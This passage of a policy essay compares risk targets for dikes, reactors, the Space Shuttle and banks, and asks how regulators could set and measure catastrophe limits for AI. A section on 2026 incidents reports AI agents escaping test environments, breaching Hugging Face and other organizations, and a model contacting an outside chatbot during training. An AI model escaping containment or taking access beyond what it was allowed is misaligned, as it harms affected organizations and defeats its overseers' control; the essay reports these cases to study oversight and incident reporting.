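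The evacuation assumption explains only part of the change. In the formula above, it raises the allowed flood probability by a factor of 2 to 2.5, but Schiermonnikoog's limit would rise tenfold. The rest must come from the simulations and perhaps from rounding, since the limits are set at intervals of about a factor of three (100, 300, 1,000 and so on).

The minister had a reasonable case. Strengthening a dike that doesn't need it takes money from dikes that do, and the calculation is cautious because it ignores people who shelter upstairs. He was less convincing when he called the standards independent and non-political. Politicians made a value judgement when they voted for 1 in 100,000, and so does anyone who decides how optimistic to be about an evacuation that has never happened. Members of parliament asked whether the new limit would make a dike last longer only on paper, because failure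 would become acceptable sooner.

They could ask because the minister had to publish the assumption and defend it. Vellinga-Beemsterboer (2026), in *Motie van het lid Vellinga-Beemsterboer c.s*, recalled an earlier motion asking the government to wait until it had consulted the islands further and noted that the process could take up to two more years. In mid-April 2026 the government had not made its final decision, according to Nationaal Park Schiermonnikoog's *Mededeling 1Eilaun Schiermonnikoog* (2026). A catastrophe target would depend on similar assumptions, such as how many groups would attempt an attack and how often safeguards would stop them. If officials could revise those without publishing them, they could loosen every requirement on developers while truthfully telling parliament that the target had not changed.

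### Goals for American reactors

The US Congress never set a numerical risk limit for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public and leaves the regulator to define that. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes how long the regulator took to do so. Regulators at first assumed a severe hypothetical accident and required designs that would contain it. Nobody had a method for calculating the risk of an ordinary power reactor until 1975.

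In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, suggested limiting the probability of a serious accident, one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, to 1 in a million per reactor-year. In 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety philosophy. The advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980. It regarded choosing safety criteria as mainly a social and political task, but the NRC's presidentially appointed commissioners made the choice, adopting provisional goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986.

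The final policy has two quantitative objectives:

- The risk that an average person living within a mile of a plant dies promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant among people living within ten miles should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. The 1983 version used 50 miles.

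These objectives limit the risk to a person but not the number of people one accident could kill. A reactor beside a city and one in a desert could both comply, though an accident near the city would kill far more people. The 1980 draft gave extra weight to large accidents through a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Applied as a power, it makes one accident that causes 1,000 early deaths count like nearly 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. The 1986 objectives include no such weighting. Dutch law does take the size of a disaster into account, and so would any catastrophe target.

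### Why the regulator counts damaged cores

NRC staff mostly use core damage frequency, the expected number of times per reactor-year that a reactor loses cooling so badly that its fuel is severely damaged. The usual benchmark is 1 in 10,000. They also use large early release frequency, which covers accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can leave. Its usual benchmark is 1 in 100,000. They rarely use estimates of deaths.

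Uncertainty grows with each step between a broken pump and a death. Analysts first estimate how often the core is damaged, then how much radioactive material escapes, then where the wind takes it and whom it harms. The 1986 policy statement warned that knowledge of how a melting core behaves, and how well the containment building withstands it, was poor because of a lack of experience. A regulator who limits only the frequency of core damage avoids most of this uncertainty.

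A regulator can limit core damage instead of deaths if someone has calculated once how likely core damage is to kill people nearby. When the NRC set its goals, around 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and the limit for prompt deaths was a thousandth of that, about 5 in 10 million. If a large early release would kill 3 in 100 of the people living within a mile, and such releases are held to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, each of those people has a yearly risk of 3 in 10 million, which is within the limit. For cancer, the limit was about 2 in a million. If core damage would cause a fatal cancer in 4 of every 1,000 people within ten miles, a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would give a risk of 4 in 10 million, a fifth of the limit.

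The benchmark of 1 in 10,000 also reflects what engineers could demonstrate. The advisory committee wanted separate limits on core melts and radioactive releases because it doubted that anyone could show a much lower core melt frequency with high confidence. The risks from sabotage, earthquakes and several things failing together were too hard to calculate.

The different limits are not fully consistent. In 1986 the commissioners proposed a guideline of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release. A year later the committee suggested that the containment should prevent a large release in at least nine out of ten core melts. With a core melt frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, this allows one large release per 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as many as the guideline. There was also no agreement on what "large" meant, and in 1993 the NRC's staff proposed giving up on a definition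 because the guideline was stricter than the health objectives behind it.

### No such thing as a miss

The Dutch inspectorate can identify the dikes that fail the standard, but a plant that misses the NRC's safety goals isn't in violation. The 1986 statement treats the goals as one factor among several in licensing decisions, and plants still have to comply with ordinary regulations. The advisory committee wanted staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations were good enough, not to judge particular plants. The commissioners dropped the core melt objective from the final statement, and 11 years later Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, was still advising them on whether to make it a fundamental goal. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, noted that the statement was not a regulation but had influenced the guidelines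 for backfits, the improvements the NRC orders at existing plants.

The policy also contains an unresolved tension. The commissioners said they aimed for reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would occur at an American plant. About 100 reactors have run in the United States for the 40 years since then. If each had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one such accident would have been 33%. None occurred, but by the rule of three, 4,000 reactor-years without core damage show only that the average frequency is below about 7.5 in 10,000 per year.

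Commercial reactors worldwide provide a larger sample, with roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Five reactors have suffered core damage that nearly everyone counts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the American benchmark. But a single tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima, and counting them as one accident lowers the rate to one per 6,700 reactor-years.

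At the benchmark rate, one would expect two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. Three or more would occur by chance about a third of the time, but five or more independent accidents only about 5% of the time. Critics who count reactors therefore have fairly good evidence that the calculations are too optimistic, though defenders can count accidents instead and answer that the record is unremarkable.

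Defenders also object to the sample. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that lacked the kind of containment American plants have, and the NRC's benchmark never applied to it. Operators have fixed many of the faults that caused past accidents, so the old rate should overstate today's risk. Critics reply that the count already leaves out several partial meltdowns at early or smaller reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. They add that people learn what a calculation left out only after an accident, which makes it too easy to excuse each accident as a special case. The NRC's advisory committee had listed "inevitable incompleteness in analysis" as a limit of the method.

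The critics are right that the worldwide record is a fair test of the industry's calculations in general. Japanese utilities now report core damage frequencies of between about 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for their operating reactors, far below the observed rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years. The record is much weaker evidence about any one American plant, whose design, site and operators may be better than average. Even after 20,000 reactor-years, the conclusion depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three.

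### One Shuttle, many estimates

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, a report for the presidential commission on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that, on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

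The people who had studied the main engines disagreed just as widely about the chance that these would cause a failure.

| Who estimated | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The highest estimate is at least 1,000 times the lowest, a wider gap than the 250-fold difference between the groups that estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Unlike those groups, the people who made these estimates were all assessing the same machine, and they had 250,000 seconds of engine running time to study.

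Feynman used that record, in which the engines had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of the running time and three in the second. He guessed that at least one surprise was likely in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so he put the chance at 1 in 500 for each engine on each flight, before adding the problems that engineers knew about and hadn't solved. For the solid-fuel boosters he relied on the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or 1 in 25. That count included the early mistakes of new designs, and Feynman considered 1 in 50 more reasonable without them. He thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

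NASA's managers rejected this comparison because the earlier rockets had carried no crew. With people on board, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Officials also treated successful flights as proof of safety. Before the failure of a booster joint destroyed Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints on earlier flights, by up to a third of the rings' radius. They took comfort from a test in which a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that engineers had not designed the rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that they didn't understand the joint.

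Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of losing a Shuttle by then was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and 22% by the engineers'. That single accident was therefore strong evidence for the engineers' estimate, which made it almost 900 times as likely. The Shuttle's later history also supported the engineers. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in 2003, and by the end of the program in 2011 NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

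The engineers had been too optimistic as well. Near the end of the program, NASA analysts used what they had learned since to recalculate the risk of the early flights, and got about 1 in 10 per flight. At that risk, the 24 flights before Challenger had an 8% chance of all succeeding. The estimate comes from a model, and nobody can check it against more early flights. Still, it suggests that the risk of a new technology can be higher than even the pessimists believe.

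NASA then set an explicit limit for the spacecraft that SpaceX and Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. The probability of losing the crew must be no more than 1 in 270 per mission. Confirming this from flight records would take about 810 missions without a death, so NASA judges compliance by calculation, supplemented by tests. The limit is about four times stricter than the Shuttle's record and 370 times looser than the risk its managers claimed. As the customer, NASA chose the number, and it can defend that choice more easily than an AI regulator could because the people at risk are a few astronauts who know the danger and have volunteered.

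### What AI regulators would have to do without

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies, and the EU's AI Office discussed thresholds. The OECD's account of the discussion has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that frontier AI systems are new, general-purpose and constantly changing, and that there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

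Dike engineers deal with water and soil, which don't change their behavior in response to the engineers' calculations. The climate is changing, but slowly enough for a review of the standards every 12 years. People who misuse AI look for whatever the safeguards miss, so safeguards that worked last year may not work this year. The NRC's advisers found sabotage among the hardest things to include in their calculations, and it is one of the main concerns in AI risk.

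Reactors and dikes also fail in a limited number of ways. The dikes with the worst results mostly had the same two problems, slopes that might slide and water seeping underneath. Almost any reactor accident that endangers the public must first damage the core, so core damage can serve as a proxy for many different accidents. An AI-assisted biological attack and a loss of control share no such step, so an AI regulator would need several proxies and would have to guess how much of the total risk each one covered.

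Feynman contrasted two ways of developing an engine. Aircraft engine makers usually test the materials, then the parts, then the assembled engine, so they learn how each part fails. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, and when turbine blades cracked, finding out why was slow and expensive. AI developers work more like NASA did. They train a whole model and then test it for faults, so an analyst has no separately tested parts whose failure rates could be multiplied.

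The number of similar units matters too. The Dutch could recognize absurd flood probabilities because the same dikes had stood through decades of high water. Frontier AI models don't build up such a record, because developers replace them too soon. Spaceflight is the closest of the three to AI, with a new design, few flights and managers under schedule pressure, and its official estimate was the furthest off.

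The history of reactor limits partly supports the pushback at the summit. People proposed limits for reactors before they could calculate the risk, and the argument over those limits gave them reasons to improve the calculations. But when the NRC adopted its provisional goals in 1983, it barred their use in licensing and hearings during a two-year trial. Meanwhile, staff compared a few past decisions with what the goals would have recommended. The decisions and the goals mostly agreed, although the staff cautioned that this depended on how one applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. An AI regulator could run the same kind of trial by publishing risk estimates beside decisions made on other grounds. Because those estimates differ a hundredfold between experts, it should expect the goals and the decisions to agree under some experts' numbers and conflict under others'.

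## Near misses as evidence of risk

Investigators learn far more from an incident than from a year without one, if they can tell how close it came to a catastrophe. Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, but most catastrophes require several things to go wrong, and people can observe incidents, called precursors, in which only some of them do. By counting precursors and estimating how likely each was to become a catastrophe, analysts can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for reactors since 1979.

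### How the NRC scores a near miss

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program looks for events that could have led to core damage, which almost any dangerous reactor accident has to pass through. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Plant operators report every event that the regulations list, such as the failure of a safety system.
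2. Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports for warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and drops about 85% of them.
3. Analysts take a computer model of the plant, enter whatever failed as having failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining defenses would have failed too.
4. A second analyst and a manager review the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on a precursor.

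An event usually counts as a precursor if it had at least a 1 in a million chance of leading to core damage. If the chance was at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a significant precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid while one of its two backup generators is under repair. Analysts treat the storm and the repair as certain because both have already happened. The other generator has a 5% chance of failing, and if it fails, there is a 2% chance that operators won't restore power before the fuel overheats. The event therefore had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core, even if the second generator started and nobody outside the plant noticed anything.

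Analysts also score faults that were present when no emergency occurred. If a generator turns out to have been broken for three months, the plant was at higher risk for all of that time. A fault that raised the yearly frequency of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 would add 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage over those three months.

To turn these chances into a rate, analysts add them up and divide by operating time:

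frequency of core damage ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Here p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each event would lead to core damage, and T is the number of reactor-years in which the events occurred. The sum in brackets is the expected number of core damage accidents from those events.

### What the program has found

*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the first analysts found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, 23 times the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 that the NRC's staff use today. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 1.6 in 10,000.

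The NRC lists 41 significant precursors from 1969 to 1979, leaving out the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because the core there was damaged. The estimated chances that these events would lead to core damage add up to almost exactly 1, so one would have expected about one core damage accident, and American plants had one in those years. This agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. The program began a few months after the accident, so the analysts already knew which kinds of failure to look for. Also, with an expected number of 1, anything from no accidents to three would have been unsurprising.

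Two events account for 0.7 of that total. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, and operators kept the core cool with other pumps. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 0.4. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, faulty instruments cut off the plant's normal supply of cooling water and misled the operators about how much was left. Analysts put the chance of core damage in that event at 0.3.

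A precursor can be useful even if its calculated probability is wrong. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and analysts later put the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months after the event, the same kind of valve stuck open during the accident at Three Mile Island. One accident can't show that 1 in 1,000 was too low, but the Davis-Besse event had already shown that the valve needed attention.

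Significant precursors have since become rare, with 16 after 1979 and the last at Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 10 ordinary precursors for 2024, nine from that year's 165 event reports and one from an inspection. It counts 74 over the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) counted 138 for the ten years to 2018. In fiscal 2025, no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for a report to Congress, according to the Federal Register (2026).

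Some of this decline may come from changes in how analysts count. Sattison warned against reading long-term trends into the reports, because the screening rules and the models had changed often. The NRC thinks its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, since the old rules ignored the failure of one safety system when a backup was available. It also thinks the simpler calculations of the time may have overstated the danger of some events.

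The program also gave the NRC a measurable target. The agency's strategic plan allowed no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC 1999). By the current list, American plants would have exceeded that limit in seven years of the 1970s and most recently in 1986.

### The same sum for AI

Suppose that ten companies have each developed frontier models for ten years, which makes 100 developer-years. No catastrophe has happened, but a panel judges that three incidents had chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of becoming one. The estimated risk is

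(0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001) / 100 = 1.11 in 10,000 per developer-year

The absence of a catastrophe would show much less, because by the rule of three it would establish only that the risk is below 3 in 100. But 90% of the precursor estimate comes from the worst incident, so the estimate is only as reliable as the panel's judgement of that incident.

| Change in the panel's judgement | Risk per developer-year |
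|---|---|
| None | 1.11 in 10,000 |
| Smallest chance ten times higher | 1.20 in 10,000 |
| Middle chance ten times higher | 2.01 in 10,000 |
| Largest chance ten times higher | 10.1 in 10,000 |
| Largest chance ten times lower | 0.21 in 10,000 |

The estimate also applies to a single developer. With ten developers, the yearly risk to the world would be about 11 in 10,000, so it would have exceeded a worldwide limit of 1 in 10,000 long ago.

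The NRC can calculate its largest chances from plant models whose parts have known failure rates. AI has no validated risk models, so a panel would have to judge them, and experts' judgements of AI risk can differ a hundredfold. The panel would face a narrower question than the forecasters who estimated the risk of extinction, because it would know what the agents did, which defenses worked and how long the incident lasted. Its members could argue about specific steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that observed incidents can also be fed into a Bayesian network to correct the estimates for future ones. But according to Sattison, when an event doesn't fit anywhere in the model, the model may be inadequate. AI incidents often wouldn't fit, because nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system might fail.

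AI also changes faster than reactors do. A reactor that came close to an accident last year is much the same machine this year, so last year's estimate still applies. An AI incident with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming catastrophic might have had a 1 in 100 chance with agents a year more advanced. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents behaving like those in an incident that July could take over the whole internet. A precursor estimate based on the July agents could not show whether he is right.

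### The incidents of 2026

The July incident began during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills. Agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators traced the activity to 9–13 July and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its part on 21 July.

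The incident caused little harm, but the exposure was substantial because an unreleased model had reached a company with no part in the test. Detection was also poor. OpenAI noticed ten days after the first recorded action, after the victim had already gone public. It then took only two days to tell the public.

Anthropic then found three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to real organizations, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, an article by a manager at a security company. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed them. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case in September.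 Some of the tests were misconfigured, leaving a route to the internet open. An NRC analyst would treat an open route like the broken generator, as a danger for as long as it stayed open, whether or not a model used it.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent does not mean the agent attacked anyone. The complaint also cites incidents involving Australian government websites. If the claim is right, public services were exposed in a country whose regulators do not oversee OpenAI's tests.

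The complaint describes another episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent got out of its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, much faster than in July, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

Organizations other than model developers also run such tests. In October, agents from the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, another research organization. Epoch AI noticed the agents but could not confirm Trajectory Labs' statement that they ran on Google's Gemini (AndreyEx, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*). A reporting duty that applied only to the model's developer might miss a case like this.

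### What developers have to report

California and New York require large developers to report what SB 53 calls critical safety incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, contains a similar commitment.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
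| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | The same, by California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

For near misses, SB 53's definitions of an incident matter more than its reporting deadlines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes the law's four kinds of incident. Three require that someone has already been harmed: death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens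 in a test designed to bring out that behavior.

The July incident injured nobody and took place during a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it fell outside all four categories. Yet it was among the most informative near misses of the year. The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, though collecting them is a standard part of detecting danger in other high-risk industries.

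American reactor operators must report any departure from the conditions of their license and any failure of a safety function, even if no one was in danger. NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant, so they would probably notice if an operator failed to report. Penalties are also severe, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute".

### Missing reports and extra reports

If companies report only some of their incidents, the precursor estimate will be too low, and by how much depends on which ones they leave out. In the example with three incidents, leaving out the smallest would change the estimate by less than 1%. Leaving out the largest, which a company has the most reason not to report, would cut it from 1.11 to 0.11 in 10,000.

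Punishing companies for what they report can discourage reporting. The 80 incidents that OpenAI allegedly described to investigators are now part of a case in which California seeks $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. Sattison lists fear of repercussions among the barriers that a precursor program has to remove. American aviation reduces that fear partly through a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which gives pilots who report their own mistakes limited protection from penalties. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for prompt reports and reserve heavy penalties for concealment.

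Companies also miss incidents unintentionally. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Mature reporting systems miss incidents too. The NRC should have included a fiscal 2023 event at a Kansas City hospital in its annual report to Congress, but did not identify it until July 2025 because of what it called staff oversight.

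Better monitoring creates the opposite problem, because it can raise the number of reported incidents without any increase in danger. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Some of those must have been found because people had started looking harder. A rise in reports could also come from more danger or more agents at work, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which. The Office for National Statistics doesn't have this problem with inflation, because checking prices more carefully doesn't in itself raise the measured rate.

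Tens of thousands of small incidents can also dominate the estimate. If 20,000 of them each had a 1 in a million chance of becoming catastrophic, they would add up to 0.02, nearly twice as much as the three serious incidents together. If each had a 1 in a billion chance, they would add almost nothing. No panel could tell these two chances apart, so the regulator would need a cut-off like the NRC's, and its choice would affect the result.

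A regulator would also need rules for counting incidents. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the complaint described in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, and a regulator could record that as one incident or as hundreds. Some reports would turn out not to involve AI. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US air traffic in November, the homeland security secretary said that a contact suspected superintelligent AI. Investigators traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

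### Whether small accidents predict large ones

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers still quote this ratio, and many concluded from it that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. If that were true of AI, a regulator could track the risk of catastrophe by counting incidents.

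Critics answer that small and large accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and investigators found that the company had treated its low personal injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe. The explosion happened after a tower was overfilled with fuel, which handrails and hard hats do nothing to prevent. Supporters of the ratio can reply that careless management causes both kinds of accident. That is sometimes true, but then the small accidents are evidence about the management, and the ratio itself doesn't explain why large accidents happen.

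The nuclear data support the critics. Analysts found about 15 precursors a year for 1969–1979 and 29 a year for 1980–1981, yet the estimated frequency of core damage fell by a factor of 14. In the ten years to 2024, two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator who tracked only the number of precursors would have missed both the earlier fall in estimated risk and the later concentration of risk in two events.

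Precursor analysis avoids Heinrich's assumption because it weights each event by how far along the path to core damage it went. For AI, the weighting would have to distinguish a chatbot that insults a customer from an agent that escapes its test environment, since only the second has completed a step toward a loss of control. Even with this weighting, incidents on one path are little help in estimating the risk from others. A hundred escapes from test environments would not help estimate the risk that terrorists use a model to make a pathogen. The NRC's precursor program has a similar gap because it excludes reports about plant security.

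### Could incidents provide a monthly reading?

A regulator could publish a monthly index by adding up the chances that each of that month's incidents would have led to catastrophe, but it would behave very differently from the inflation rate. If two events in ten years account for most of the risk, as they did for American reactors, the index would sit near zero in nearly every month and jump in two. Officials would learn little from the quiet months. Each jump would also be hard to interpret, because it would depend on one panel's judgement of one event.

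Analyzing near misses also takes time. The NRC's report on 2024 came out in April 2025, and its analysts did not finish scoring the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1997. AI companies' detailed logs of what their agents did should make it faster to reconstruct events, but the first figure would still be provisional, and revising the largest probability could change the index tenfold.

The more serious difference from inflation is that a precursor index would begin with reports from the companies it was used to judge, whereas statisticians collect prices themselves. A regulator would need its own access to logs and tests before it could treat a fall in the index as good news.

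A yearly limit on serious near misses, like the NRC's, would be easier to use than a monthly index. It could allow, say, one AI incident a year with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming catastrophic. The panel would then only have to decide whether each incident crossed that line, though its members would still disagree about incidents near it. Monthly figures would work better for measures that need no judgement about catastrophe, such as the time between an agent's first unauthorized action and its discovery. That delay was ten days for Hugging Face and, if California's account is right, minutes in the September episode. A shorter delay gives people more chance to stop an incident, but it doesn't show how likely the incident was to become a catastrophe.

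## Turning a tolerated crisis probability into a bank capital requirement

Banking crises, like reactor accidents, are rare and costly, and nobody can observe their probability. Bank regulators still need rules that a bank can follow every day, and the most important is a capital requirement. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders stand to lose. A bank with €100 of assets and €8 of capital can lose €8 before it owes more than it owns. Regulators usually express capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one.

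Cecchetti and Tucker (2015), in *Is There Macroprudential Policy without International Cooperation?*, worked out how a government could derive such a percentage from a crisis probability that politicians choose. Theirs is the closest existing design for a catastrophe target. While regulators were negotiating Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, Stephen Cecchetti was chief economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the negotiators, and Paul Tucker was a deputy governor of the Bank of England. Tucker would delegate power only where outsiders can monitor the objective.

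### From a tolerance to a published number

Cecchetti and Tucker argue that a government can set a standard of resilience rather than try to define or measure financial stability, which a common objection holds to be impossible. Under this standard, the financial system must be able to keep payments, credit and insurance going through large shocks, and the public decides how often it will tolerate a failure.

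They start from the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustain. In most years the gap is small. In a crisis it is very large, with few outcomes in between, so they can draw a line separating crises from ordinary recessions. This gives them two quantities:

- p, the probability that output falls below the line
- s, the severity of the crisis, meaning how deep the slump is on average if output does fall below the line.

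Legislators set, or at least endorse, the highest values that society will tolerate, (p*, s*). Officials can't steer by these, because they can't observe p or s. Cecchetti and Tucker therefore treat both as the result of things that officials know more about:

(p, s) = g(n, Z)

Here n describes the shocks that hit the economy, including how often they come and how large they are. Z is a set of observable features of the economy and the financial system, such as how much capital banks have, how quickly their lenders can withdraw money, and how much debt households and companies owe. The function g is a model of how these features amplify or absorb a shock. Running the model backward gives

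Z* = g⁻¹(p*, s*; n)

which is the state of the financial system that just meets the target. The authority would publish Z* and keep the actual Z on the safe side of it. Z* would then be an operational target that outsiders could compare with banks' accounts.

Cecchetti and Tucker only conjecture that g can be inverted for a large class of models. When Z contains a single number, inverting g is easy. If Z contains capital and easily sold assets, many combinations give the same p, and experts have to choose one even though each is costly for different banks. The limit on severity can also be stricter than the limit on probability. If 8% capital brings p down to p* but keeping the average slump within s* takes 9%, banks need 9%.

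### A crisis every 70 years

To illustrate p*, Cecchetti and Tucker suggest that public anger after 2008 makes it a mistake to tolerate a financial collapse more often than about once every 70 years. If collapses came more often, someone could live through one as a young worker and another as a pensioner. They also ask whether anybody wants a system so safe that crises come only every thousand or 5 million years. Some of the risk-taking that leads to crises may also fund investments that make people richer.

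Their limit would be a big change from the historical rate they cite, which is 79 crises in 14 countries between 1870 and 2008, or about one every 25 years per country.

Crises that occur once in 70 years on average can still come close together. If the probability is 1 in 70 every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, a person who lives to 80 has a 32% chance of experiencing two or more. At the historical rate of 1 in 25, the chance is 83%. To limit that chance to 5%, a parliament would have to set p* at about 1 in 225. Legislators who vote for "once in 70 years" may therefore overestimate the protection they are promising.

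The figure was the two economists' interpretation of public opinion, and officials had not settled on a figure of their own. Four years later, Kohn (2019), a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, still listed the necessary degree of resilience among the questions needing more research.

### One target, two rules

A toy version shows how much depends on g. Suppose Z is just the capital ratio in percent, and each extra two points of capital halve the yearly probability of a crisis:

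p = a × 2^(−Z/2)

The parameter a is the probability of a crisis if banks had no capital at all. Experts have to estimate it, because no country runs its banks that way. Setting p equal to p* and solving for Z gives

Z* = 2 × log₂(a/p*)

With p* = 1/70, two teams of experts could reach different rules.

| Value of a | Crisis probability with no capital | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 16/70 | 23% a year | 8% |
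| 8/70 | 11% a year | 6% |

For a bank with risk-weighted assets of €1 trillion, the difference is €20 billion of shareholders' money. If the regulator requires 6% and a is really 16/70, the probability of a crisis is 1 in 35, twice what parliament allowed. The error would be hard to detect from experience. Someone who initially thought the two values of a equally likely would still give the higher one a 39% chance after 30 years without a crisis.

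Experts also choose how fast capital reduces the risk. If halving the probability takes three percentage points of capital instead of two, the first team's requirement rises from 8% to 12%.

Something similar has happened with real requirements. After the 2008 crisis, the Bank of England judged that British banks needed capital of around 11% of risk-weighted assets. This was lower than other estimates, including those of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of national regulators behind the Basel rules. According to Demekas's *Building an Effective Financial Stability Policy Framework*, the Bank justified the lower figure by pointing to new arrangements for dealing with failing banks, which it expected to make crises less likely and less costly. That claim about g is reasonable, but it was untested, since no large British bank had yet failed under those arrangements.

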